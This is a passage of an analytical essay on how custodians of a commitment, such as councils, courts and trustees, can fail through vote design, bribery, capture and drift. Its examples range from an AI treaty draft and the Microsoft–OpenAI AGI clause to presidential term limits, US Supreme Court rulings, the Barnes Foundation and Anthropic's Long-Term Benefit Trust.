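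Requiring a second vote before release helps only if that vote is at least partly independent of the first. If the two votes are completely independent, the probability that two of three custodians approve a bad proposal both times is about 0.005%, compared with 0.725% for one vote. But if the same bribe or forged evidence still influences the custodians, the second vote will go the same way as the first, and the probability remains 0.725%.

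A waiting period between the vote and the release also reduces the risk, because it gives other people time to find out what went wrong. If outside auditors have an even chance of exposing a false release and can stop it, the risk halves whatever its cause. In the example with two of three custodians and a common cause, it falls from 2.7% to about 1.4%. Delay is therefore one of the few remedies for common-cause failure, as long as whatever fooled the custodians has not also fooled the auditors. But it also holds up every justified release, which matters most in an emergency.

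### Releasing a little at a time

A council can also lift part of a commitment and see what happens. A detailed design appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines roughly as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

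The draft sorts AI training runs by how much computation they use. Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both countries must approve each run in writing, and a technical body can pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Custodians with these powers can approve a single case, watch the results and reverse their decision.

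Voting in stages helps because new evidence arrives between the votes. If custodians vote three times but learn nothing in between, they are only repeating the same vote, as in the last section. Staging also requires some idea of which step is irreversible. The treaty's drafters admit that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, so they set the limits low.

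### If the custodians never act

Every release rule needs a default for when the custodians die, quarrel or do nothing. The commitment can stay in force, it can lapse on a set date, or the decision can pass to someone else.

The choice of default determines who gains from obstruction. If the commitment stays in force by default, people who oppose release need only keep n − k + 1 custodians from agreeing. If it lapses by default, people who want release need only stop the custodians from voting to renew it. If the three unanimous custodians had to vote to keep a commitment in force, the 14.3% chance that at least one of them would be absent would become a chance of false release instead of deadlock. For an irreversible step, the safer default is therefore that the commitment stays in force, with some outside procedure for filling empty seats so that vacancies do not keep it in force forever.

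The draft treaty mostly follows this pattern. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can loosen the rules only by consensus. A review conference meets every three years. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits alone, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. The expiry protects against an official who overreaches, but if the official lowers a limit because of a new danger, either country can restore the old one by withholding its consent.

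Leaving a rule unchanged can also loosen it. In their 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a deadlocked council left a limit on computation unchanged for three years, the limit would allow AI abilities that had once required 27 times as much computation. Partly for this reason, the treaty would also restrict the research behind this progress. A commitment written as a number therefore needs custodians who can agree to update it, even if nobody wants to lift it.

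### Who decides whether the condition is met

A rule can require that certain conditions be met, in addition to votes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in place until two conditions hold. Most scientists must agree that developers "will be" safe and keep control when they build it, and the public must strongly buy in to the idea. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

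A ban that is "not lifted before" two conditions hold, one depending on scientists and the other on the public, works like a commitment with two custodians who must both agree to release it. Scientists and the public would both have to be wrong for the ban to be lifted by mistake. This is reassuring unless the same persuasive material reaches both groups. The wording also makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that both hold and still keep the ban.

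The drafters named nobody to decide whether either condition holds. Scientists might disagree about whether 80% of them amounts to a broad consensus, and about who counts as a scientist. Public support is easier to measure, but it is just as hard to decide whether it amounts to strong buy-in. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organizers' polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. If a later poll found 64% in favour of lifting the ban, the ban's opponents would call that strong buy-in and its defenders would not. A petition probably has to leave such questions open, because people who agree on a ban may disagree about who should decide whether the conditions for lifting it are met.

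The 2026 declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, from the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the original had "will be". A convincing demonstration of a safe method might satisfy the newer wording, but the older wording also requires confidence that developers will use that method. Without a judge, nobody has the authority to decide which wording applies.

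The ban has been demanded but is not yet law. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* on the institute's behalf but asked for practical solutions. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one way to put the ban into practice. They suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, that is, at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The treaty also provides judges, but the first two would be governments with a great deal to gain from superintelligence.

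Microsoft and OpenAI tried the opposite approach, with a named judge and a vague condition. Their partnership gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), so both companies needed to know when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was open to dispute. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. An accountant could check that figure, but a company could reach it with a popular product that was far from general intelligence.

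In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would act as custodian and verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The panel could not act first. It could only confirm or refuse a declaration, which is roughly the one-bit power of the "Last Judge". The announcement did not include the panel's size or voting rule. This division of labour made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and needed somebody else's agreement.

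The contract also set two different defaults in case the panel never verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft had no such date and would last until the panel verified AGI, so the payments could go on indefinitely.

The panel lasted six months and apparently never had a declaration to verify. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed. In April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. The announcement did not mention a panel, and Willison concluded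 that the AGI clause was dead.

Microsoft and OpenAI had replaced a custodian, the panel, with a fixed date. A date suits a dispute about money, since each side can put a price on it, but it would not suit a long reflection, which might be unfinished when the date arrived. The companies could make the change without asking the panel because its only authority came from their contract, which they were free to rewrite.

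## How custodians are captured through appointment, removal and pressure

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their expert panel openly. A party that can't abolish its custodian, or doesn't want to be seen doing so, can keep the body and take control of its members. A captured court is often more useful to a president than no court, because its approval makes a false release look lawful.

### Choosing, removing and outnumbering the members

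Under Bolivia's 2009 constitution, voters elect the judges of the constitutional court, which seems to guard against capture by appointment. But each candidate first needs the approval of two thirds of the legislature, which President Evo Morales's party dominated. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, describes two rulings that let him run again. In 2013 the court decided that his first term did not count towards the limit of two, because it had begun under the old constitution. In 2017, a year after he lost a referendum on a further term, the court abolished the limit, partly on the ground that it violated the human right to take part in politics. The court added that the drafters had accepted the limit only as a compromise and had never really wanted it, although they put it in four articles. Most constitutions are full of compromises,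 so a court could use the same reasoning to remove many other limits on a president.

Long, staggered terms slow capture through appointment. A governor of the US Federal Reserve serves for 14 years, and with seven seats on the board, one term ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to expire needs most of two presidential terms to choose a majority. Dismissing governors would be much faster, because each dismissal creates a vacancy. Staggered terms therefore protect a body only if its members are also hard to remove.

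In 2009, President Mamadou Tandja of Niger removed the judges who had ruled against him. He was near the end of his second and last term when he proposed a referendum to give himself three more years. The constitutional court ruled that the referendum was unlawful because the constitution did not allow anyone to amend the term limit. The judges had no way to keep their posts. Tandja disbanded the court, appointed new judges, ruled by decree and held his referendum anyway. He stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010.

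A government can also weaken a court's independence without removing any judges, by limiting its powers or adding seats. Hungary did both to the court that Elster had cited as a real case of a society binding itself. In 2010 a government with a two-thirds majority in parliament barred the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws, and a year later enlarged it from 11 judges to 15. If the four new judges are loyal, a government needs only four of the original 11 for a majority, instead of six.

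Shrinking a body can also disable it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that if the law requires an agency to have a minimum number of members present, the US Senate can stop it from acting by refusing to confirm new ones. As with other kinds of obstruction, whether empty seats block a release or cause one depends on what happens by default when the body doesn't act.

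### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Bribery can be easier when there are more people to bribe, as *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed. In its example, three neighbours own a green area together, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two of the three votes and would leave each neighbour $100 worse off. The developer promises each of them $1 for voting yes, plus another $100 if that yes vote is decisive.

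Each neighbour can then compare the two votes:

| Other neighbours who vote yes | Outcome of voting no | Outcome of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No sale: $0 | No sale, $1 bribe: +$1 |
| One | No sale: $0 | Sale, $101 bribe: +$1 |
| Both | Sale: −$100 | Sale, $1 bribe: −$99 |

Voting yes is $1 better in every row, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, because the sale would have gone through without it. The developer pays $3 for a decision that costs the neighbours $300, but would have had to pay more than $100 if one neighbour had decided alone.

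Talking it over does not help the neighbours, because anyone who promises to vote no can still gain $1 by voting yes. They would need an enforceable contract, or a relationship long enough for them to punish whoever broke the promise.

The trick works on a committee of any size, under any threshold short of unanimity. If all three neighbours must agree, every yes vote is decisive and the developer has to pay each of them in full, a little over $300 in total. This argument for high thresholds is separate from the one about error rates. If some members would refuse any bribe, a threshold equal to the number of other members is enough. On a council of nine with two incorruptible members, a threshold of seven would work, but the council would have to know that it had two.

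It is hard to say how often anyone buys votes this way. Dal Bó suggests his result may help explain why political influence is so cheap, and cites American data in which the benefits to certain interest groups averaged around 10,000 times what they spent. But influence could be cheap for many other reasons. The offer is complicated and probably illegal, and it works only if members trust the briber to pay.

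A cruder version may be more practical. Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tampered with juries. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, which develops a related model, cites testimony suggesting that he tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes this expects his own vote to change nothing, so he will sell it for less. Somebody who wanted to end a long reflection might only need to persuade each custodian that the others had already agreed.

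### Secret votes and open threats

Dal Bó's developer has to see how each neighbour voted. If the votes are secret, the developer can pay only according to whether the sale goes through, and must promise more than $100 to each of two neighbours, which raises the price from $3 to just over $200. Keeping the count secret as well as the names is safer. Dal Bó found that a briber who knows the count can, in principle, bring the price back down to almost nothing, though the scheme is fragile and the briber would have to announce it publicly.

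Secrecy also protects members who vote badly. Suppose that a member who is seen to support the sale loses a further $50, perhaps because voters punish him. With public votes, the developer can pay each of the three members $50 to cover this loss and again promise the $100 only for a decisive vote, which costs about $150 in total. With secret votes, the public can't tell who was responsible, so in Dal Bó's model it replaces everyone after a bad decision. The developer then has to pay two members $150 each, so secrecy is still better because it raises the cost of the bribe to $300. The two costs become equal when the loss reaches $200, and public votes then have the advantage that people can remove the guilty members and keep the honest ones.

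Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure of accountability is both strong and well informed. The second condition is harder to meet for custodians of a long reflection, because whoever is pressing them for a release may have persuaded the public first. If votes were public, voters would then punish the custodians who held out.

The model excludes threats, which can take even fewer resources than bribes. Someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, so threatening nine members need not take more resources than threatening one, as long as they all believe the threat. A unanimity rule then no longer makes capture harder. In Burundi in 2015, President Pierre Nkurunziza asked the constitutional court to rule that his first term did not count, on the grounds that the legislature had chosen him and the term limit referred to presidents elected by the people. The court agreed.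 Its vice-president had fled the country shortly before the decision, citing death threats.

### What happened to presidential term limits

Term limits offer the best evidence on how often these methods work. They are commitments with a clear end date, and in most countries a court is supposed to enforce them. Versteeg and colleagues (2020) surveyed every attempt to get round a presidential term limit from 2000 to August 2018. They covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries, counting a leader twice if he extended his time in office and then reached a second limit.

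About a third of the incumbents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution. The survey lists 60 attempts, which is about a quarter of 234, so the one-third figure presumably refers to a smaller group. Six of the 60 attempts were meant to benefit a former or future president.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
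|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Success here means getting past the term limit, whether or not the leader wins another term. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal won the right to run again in 2012 but lost the election.

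A third of the attempts failed, usually because ordinary people opposed them. Protesters in Paraguay and Burkina Faso set fire to their parliaments. In Malawi, a bill to abolish the presidential term limit fell three votes short in 2002. By the end of the year, students, churches, businesspeople and foreign donors opposed the president so strongly that a milder bill never left committee. In Zambia and Nigeria, the presidents' own parties stopped them.

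Courts mostly helped the presidents. They played some part in 30 percent of the 40 successful attempts. Colombia's was the only national court that the survey found had stopped an attempt. In Guyana, judges struck down the term limit at the request of a private citizen acting for a former president, but the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court that hears final appeals from Guyana, restored it in 2018. Versteeg and colleagues note that presidents find regional courts harder to control than national ones.

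President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia persuaded Congress to allow him a second term, and the Constitutional Court accepted the change in 2005 because it thought the usual checks on him would survive. When he sought a referendum on a third term, the court rejected it in February 2010 on two grounds. It found procedural defects by seven votes to two, though Congress could perhaps have repaired those. It also held, by five votes to four, that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, and that only a constituent assembly could do that. The court was concerned, among other things, that the longer a president stays, the more of the officials meant to check him he has chosen. Uribe stepped down, although some reports put his approval rating at 90 percent.

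### Do courts really do so badly?

Comparing twelve cases of help with one of resistance is unfair to the courts, because presidents choose where to take their case. Those who control the judges will go to court, and the rest will try parliament or give up. The five successes in six attempts through the courts mainly show that presidents are good at predicting how their courts will rule.

The figures for amendments contain the same bias. Presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded all 16 times, while those who asked for one more term failed 11 times out of 15. Versteeg and colleagues think the strongest presidents probably made the boldest proposals, so the difference doesn't show that asking for more is a better tactic.

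Attempts that never happened are a bigger problem. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but had not tried, because he knew he would fail. The survey reasonably leaves him out, even though something enforced the term limit. More than 170 of the 234 cases involved no attempt. If fear of a court prevented an attempt in just 11 of those, courts would have stopped as many attempts as they helped.

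No one knows how many presidents are deterred by courts, because countries with independent courts usually also have strong parties, a free press and voters who would object, and any of these could put a president off. The survey is therefore good evidence that a court rarely stops a president who has already decided to try, but much weaker evidence of how many never try because of a court. It also doesn't show that all 12 successes needed the court's help, since a president who can control judges may have had other options. Morales probably did need it, because he had already lost his referendum.

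The record of courts has improved a little since 2018. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that unlimited re-election is not a human right, which undermined an argument that courts had used in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia. Bolivia's constitutional court adopted this view in December 2023 and ruled against Morales. By then he was out of office and feuding with the sitting president, so the decision is weak evidence of the court's independence.

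In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled a law that would have postponed the presidential election by almost ten months and kept Macky Sall in office after his term ended. Sall accepted the ruling, and the country voted in March. There had also been protests, so the court did not act alone, but Colombia's court is no longer the only one to have stopped a president from overstaying.

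### El Salvador, step by step

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, and the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber had the job of enforcing it. They had already ruled against several of President Nayib Bukele's pandemic measures. On 1 May 2021 a new legislature, in which his party held two thirds of the seats, met for the first time and dismissed all five. The judges declared their dismissal unconstitutional, but the legislature installed their replacements that night.

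On 3 September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term. He won it in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

Bukele's allies had good reason to start with the judges, because in 2021 they could replace five judges in an evening, while a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures with an election in between. But the two-legislature requirement had no special protection. In January 2025 the legislature completed an amendment that let a single legislature change the constitution, and six months later it used the new procedure to abolish the term limit. Public resistance, which had defeated most of the failed attempts elsewhere, never became a serious obstacle because Bukele was extremely popular.

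The constitution allowed the legislature to dismiss judges only for reasons set out in law. This limit protected no judges, because the legislature also decided whether such a reason existed.

### Two American rulings on who may be fired

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in two cases it decided on 29 June 2026. President Donald Trump had tried to fire two officials whose jobs Congress had protected by allowing dismissal only for cause.

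In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president over his dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The court held that the constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected independent agencies for 91 years. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of agencies at will.

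The majority had a serious argument about accountability. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court wanted to preserve a chain of accountability from officials to the president and from the president to the people. An official whom nobody can fire is outside that chain. The court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials or the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court from removal.

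*Trump v. Cook* went the other way by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denies them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government argued that the president's finding of cause was "wholly unreviewable", which would have left Cook in much the same position as El Salvador's judges. The court disagreed and held that:

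- courts can review whether the president had cause;
- a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing;
- the protection is constitutional, because the country has had independent national banks since its founding;
- a court can keep a governor in office while the case continues.

The last of these matters most for a custodian. The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the end of the litigation. Back pay compensates the person who lost the job, but it doesn't undo the decisions somebody else made in the meantime. If a council had to approve an irreversible step, an interested party would need to control the council for only one vote, and a court that reinstated the rightful members a year later would be too late to stop it.

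The court did not decide whether Trump can fire Cook. It rejected his definition of "cause" as too lenient and hers as too strict, without giving its own, and left the facts to the lower courts. It also said that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers would pass that test.

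Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The majority based the exemption on history. If Congress created a new council to guard a long reflection and gave it power to regulate private companies, the council would have no eighteenth-century precedent, so the president could probably fire its members at will.

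Congress could repeal even the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal with an ordinary law. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's view that any such change must come through legislation. But a president may not need a new law to remove governors. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted on the day of the rulings that presidents could still dismiss them if they established cause more carefully than Trump had.

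Trump soon tried again. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House told Cook in August 2026 that he was considering firing her. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) described the fraud allegations as still unproven. A hearing slows a dismissal and exposes weak charges, but it can't stop a president from bringing new ones. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had warned in her opinion about presidents who intimidate members of the Federal Reserve into doing their bidding. Intimidation can work even if Cook keeps her seat, because the other governors have seen that a colleague may have to fight for a year or more to keep her job.

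## How judges and trustees drift from a founding purpose

In all of those cases, someone outside the body, usually a president, set out to control it. Custodians can also drift from their founding purpose when nobody is trying to move them. This drift may leave none of the evidence that capture tends to leave, such as a dismissal, a payment or a threat, because each step can be lawful and sincere. The members who take it would pass any test of independence.

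Some custodians drift because they change their minds. In 1972 Justice Harry Blackmun voted to uphold death penalty laws that most of his colleagues on the US Supreme Court struck down. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Judges can also drift without consciously changing their minds, as they apply old words to new circumstances. The wording of the constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has not changed since 1791, when executions were common.

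Drift can also build up over generations when custodians choose their successors. Suppose each generation picks successors whose views differ from its own by one unit, in a random direction. After ten generations, the custodians' views will typically be about three units from the founders' (the square root of ten), and after a hundred generations, about ten units. If the differences always lean the same way, perhaps because custodians prefer agreeable colleagues, the distances are ten and a hundred units. In both cases, no generation chooses anyone more than one unit from itself. Precedents can add up in the same way. A custodian who wants a small exception compares it with the last exception, so it looks modest, even though it might look outrageous compared with the founding text.

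### Measuring drift on the US Supreme Court

American commentators long assumed that justices keep the views they arrive with. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, using votes from 1937 to 2005. Two of the four researchers, Martin and Quinn, developed the method, and their scores now run to the October 2024 term.

The method gives each justice a position on a line from liberal to conservative and each case a cut point on the same line. A justice to the right of the cut point is more likely than not to vote for the conservative outcome. Nobody can observe the positions or the cut points directly, so a computer guesses the positions, works out which cut points would best explain the votes, uses those to improve the positions, and repeats. Justices who never served together can be placed on the same scale if other justices link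 them. William Brennan, for example, served with both Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia.

Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms, 22 drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right and three moved in both directions. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas stayed roughly where they were.

Some justices moved a long way. Blackmun scored 1.86 in 1970, his first term, which is moderately conservative and almost exactly what newspaper editorials about his nomination would have predicted. By 1990 he was one of the three justices furthest to the left. William Rehnquist scored 4.22 in 1975, further right than Thomas in 2004, but ended his career closer to the centre than to Thomas. For the justices as a group, editorials at nomination predicted first-term positions fairly well, but the typical error was 37 percent larger by the tenth term.

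A justice's drift changes the law only if it changes their vote in a case which that vote decides. Scalia moved right, but he had started so far right that the move would have changed few of his votes. Sandra Day O'Connor's smaller move to the left mattered much more. In 2003 she cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme. Epstein and colleagues estimate that in 1994 the court would have had only a 32 percent chance of upholding it.

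By the same reasoning, release under a threshold rule of k votes depends on the kth most willing custodian. Under a unanimity rule, this custodian is the most reluctant member, so everyone must drift towards release before the council allows it. However, one member who drifts towards refusal can block every release.

### Did the judges change, or the cases?

If a justice sides with defendants in 40 percent of criminal cases in one decade and 60 percent in the next, the justice may have changed, or states may have started passing harsher laws. Martin and Quinn's model separates these explanations by comparing justices who voted on the same cases. If only one justice's votes shift, the model treats the shift as a change in that justice. If all nine shift by the same amount, it treats the whole shift as a change in the cases.

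This is a reasonable assumption for ranking judges, but it means the scores can't detect a court whose members drift together. A council whose members read the same news and talk to the same people could abandon its purpose without any change in its scores. The scores can also mislead about individuals. Blackmun once insisted that the court had moved and he had not. If eight justices drift right and the ninth stays put, their votes look much as they would if the ninth had drifted left, and a model that assumes gradual change will probably show only the ninth moving.

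Other scholars soon questioned the numbers. Farnsworth (2007) set out several limitations in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. A SCOTUSblog writer, in *Academic Round-Up*, thought it obvious that justices drift but doubted that these scores were the way to measure it. *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points*, a later critique, argues that the estimated properties of the cases break the model's assumptions, and that correcting this changes the justices' estimated positions and which of them is in the middle.

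According to Ho and Morse's *New Measurement Technologies* (2017), the scores use only cases in which the justices disagreed, leave out the reasons the justices gave, and usually combine every area of law, although the justice in the middle differs from one area to another. A justice's score may also reflect a view about how to read statutes more than a political preference.

They test the method on Justice Robert Jackson, who left the court for a year to prosecute Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. In 1943 he had written the opinion that schools may not force pupils to salute the flag. In 1949, after his return, he dissented when the court protected an inflammatory speaker. Some scholars think he learned to fear disorder at Nuremberg, while others see him balancing speech against order in the same way in both opinions. By one calculation, Jackson agreed with Justice Felix Frankfurter about as often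 after the trial as before, which gives the second group some support. But Frankfurter was one of the seven who moved right over their careers, so this is weak evidence that Jackson's own views stayed the same.

The scores support the view that Jackson changed. They place him near the middle of the court before Nuremberg and at its right edge afterwards. But the scores average over different kinds of cases, which may hide a sharper change in economic cases, and the data are poor. Jackson's views on whether the Bill of Rights binds the states are disputed, yet the standard database labels no cases from 1946 to 1953 as being about that question. A search of lawyers' own case classifications found 43 such cases.

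Most long-serving justices probably changed relative to their colleagues, since the pattern is strong and several of the moves were obvious to court observers. How far they moved is much less certain. The scores also measure distance from a justice's own earlier votes, not from the constitution's purpose, so a justice who drifted may have come closer to that purpose.

It is also unclear why the justices moved. Warren Burger's most liberal terms as chief justice coincided with the only Democratic presidency of his tenure. Epstein and colleagues list presidents, public opinion, fellow justices and the wish for good press among the possible causes, but don't settle the question. A justice who adjusts to each new president without any threat or reward is drifting, but this may look a lot like capture from the outside.

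### How a trust holds trustees to a purpose

A founder who distrusts broad wording can set up a trust instead, handing property to trustees who legally own it but must use it for the purpose in the trust deed. If they use it for something else, a court can remove them and make them repay the money. In a private trust, the beneficiaries can sue. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, so in the United States the state attorney general normally acts for them. Charitable trustees keep the commitment in force, but a court holds most of the authority to release them from it.

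Courts have two main ways to use that authority. Under *cy-près*, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", a court replaces a purpose that has become impossible, illegal or impracticable with a similar one. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to campaign against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before his trustees could spend it. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to help people who had been enslaved. Under *deviation*, a court keeps the purpose but changes an instruction about how to pursue it, because circumstances the founder did not foresee have made the instruction hinder the purpose.

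Courts sometimes refuse to let trustees depart from a founder's instructions. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for charity in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. A takeover soon made them worth more than $250 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a judge said no. The money could have done more good elsewhere, but spending it in Marin was still possible. Critics thought the judge was wrong to refuse. Defenders replied that if courts released trustees whenever they found a better use for the money, a founder's instructions would mean very little.

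### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, who made a fortune from an antiseptic, created a foundation in 1922 to teach people how to look at art. He hung his collection, which came to include 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes, in groupings he designed himself at a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His trust deed required the paintings to stay exactly where they were after his death and barred the trustees from ever lending or selling them. He gave Lincoln University, a historically Black school, the right to nominate four of the five trustees as seats fell vacant. He died in 1951.

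Trustees and courts loosened Barnes's rules one at a time. In 1961, after a lawsuit by the state, the foundation began to admit the public regularly. Violette de Mazia, who had taught alongside Barnes for decades, died in 1988, and by 1991 the new leaders wanted to sell some of the paintings. They dropped the plan after protests, but a court made a one-time exception that let them send about 80 works on a world tour to pay for repairs. In 2002 the trustees asked to move the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five members to 15. Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 and the move that December. The new gallery opened in 2012, and in 2023 another judge relaxed the ban on loans.

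People who call the move a rescue point out that the foundation was close to running out of money. Barnes had required the trustees to invest cautiously, which left the endowment exposed to inflation, and local limits on visitors kept ticket sales low. Three charitable foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved. Ott heard evidence about selling land and art from outside the gallery and concluded that the sales would not raise enough. He treated the location as an instruction and education as the purpose, so he applied deviation. The new building reproduces the old rooms and the arrangement on their walls, and the ordinary working people Barnes wanted to teach can reach it much more easily. Barnes had also written that if the trust became impossible to run, its property should serve a similar purpose at an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs.

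Those who call the move a betrayal reply that Barnes despised Philadelphia's art establishment and saw the building, garden and paintings as one lesson. The trustees were short of money partly because they had spent so much on lawsuits, including a bitter one over a car park. Moving was the only affordable plan partly because the donors had made it a condition of their gifts. Lincoln University dropped its opposition while the state was promising it new funding, and its share of trustee nominations fell from four of five to five of 15. The attorney general, whose job was to defend the charity's purpose, supported the trustees, and Ott criticized his office for doing little to test their case. Students of the foundation who objected had no standing to appeal.

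Ott's decision is easy to defend on the evidence he had in 2004. The collection is intact, and many more people see it. But a court that applies the doctrine of deviation mainly asks whether trustees can still follow the founder's instructions, and trustees who have drifted for years may truthfully answer that they can't. It would help if the court also asked how they became unable to, and whether anyone had tried to raise the money without the condition. An opponent with standing and a budget could have pressed both questions.

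### Anthropic's trust

AI companies have founding purposes so broad that almost any decision can seem to fit, whereas Barnes's instructions were so precise that they became hard to follow. Anthropic says its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its custodian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power comes from special Class T shares that let it choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

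The company has since grown to seven board seats, four of which belong to the trust. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the filing divides control:

- The trust holds the only Class T share. It elects a majority of the board, has no claim on profits and never expires.
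- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors, and disappears once fewer than three founders have been in that company for 90 days.
- Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent.

The trust could therefore long outlast the founders' control, so the choice of trustees matters. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and the arrangements aim to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. At the time of the filing, one seat was empty, and the other four trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

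Anthropic's trustees select their own members, an arrangement in which small differences add up. They serve terms of only one year, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A majority can quietly decline to re-elect a colleague who keeps objecting, and a trustee who knows this may object less. The trustees also consult Anthropic, which gives the company some influence over who oversees it, although the trustees have the final vote.

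Vacancies can also weaken the trust. In early October, one of its four board seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, normally breaks a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, its appointees could not outvote the others.

It is less clear who can amend the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's consent to convert the Class T share. It concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. It also matters whether the founders' new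 share counts towards the supermajority. If the threshold were 75 percent of all votes and the share counted, the founders would need only half of the remaining votes to change the trust, which chooses most of the board.

### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

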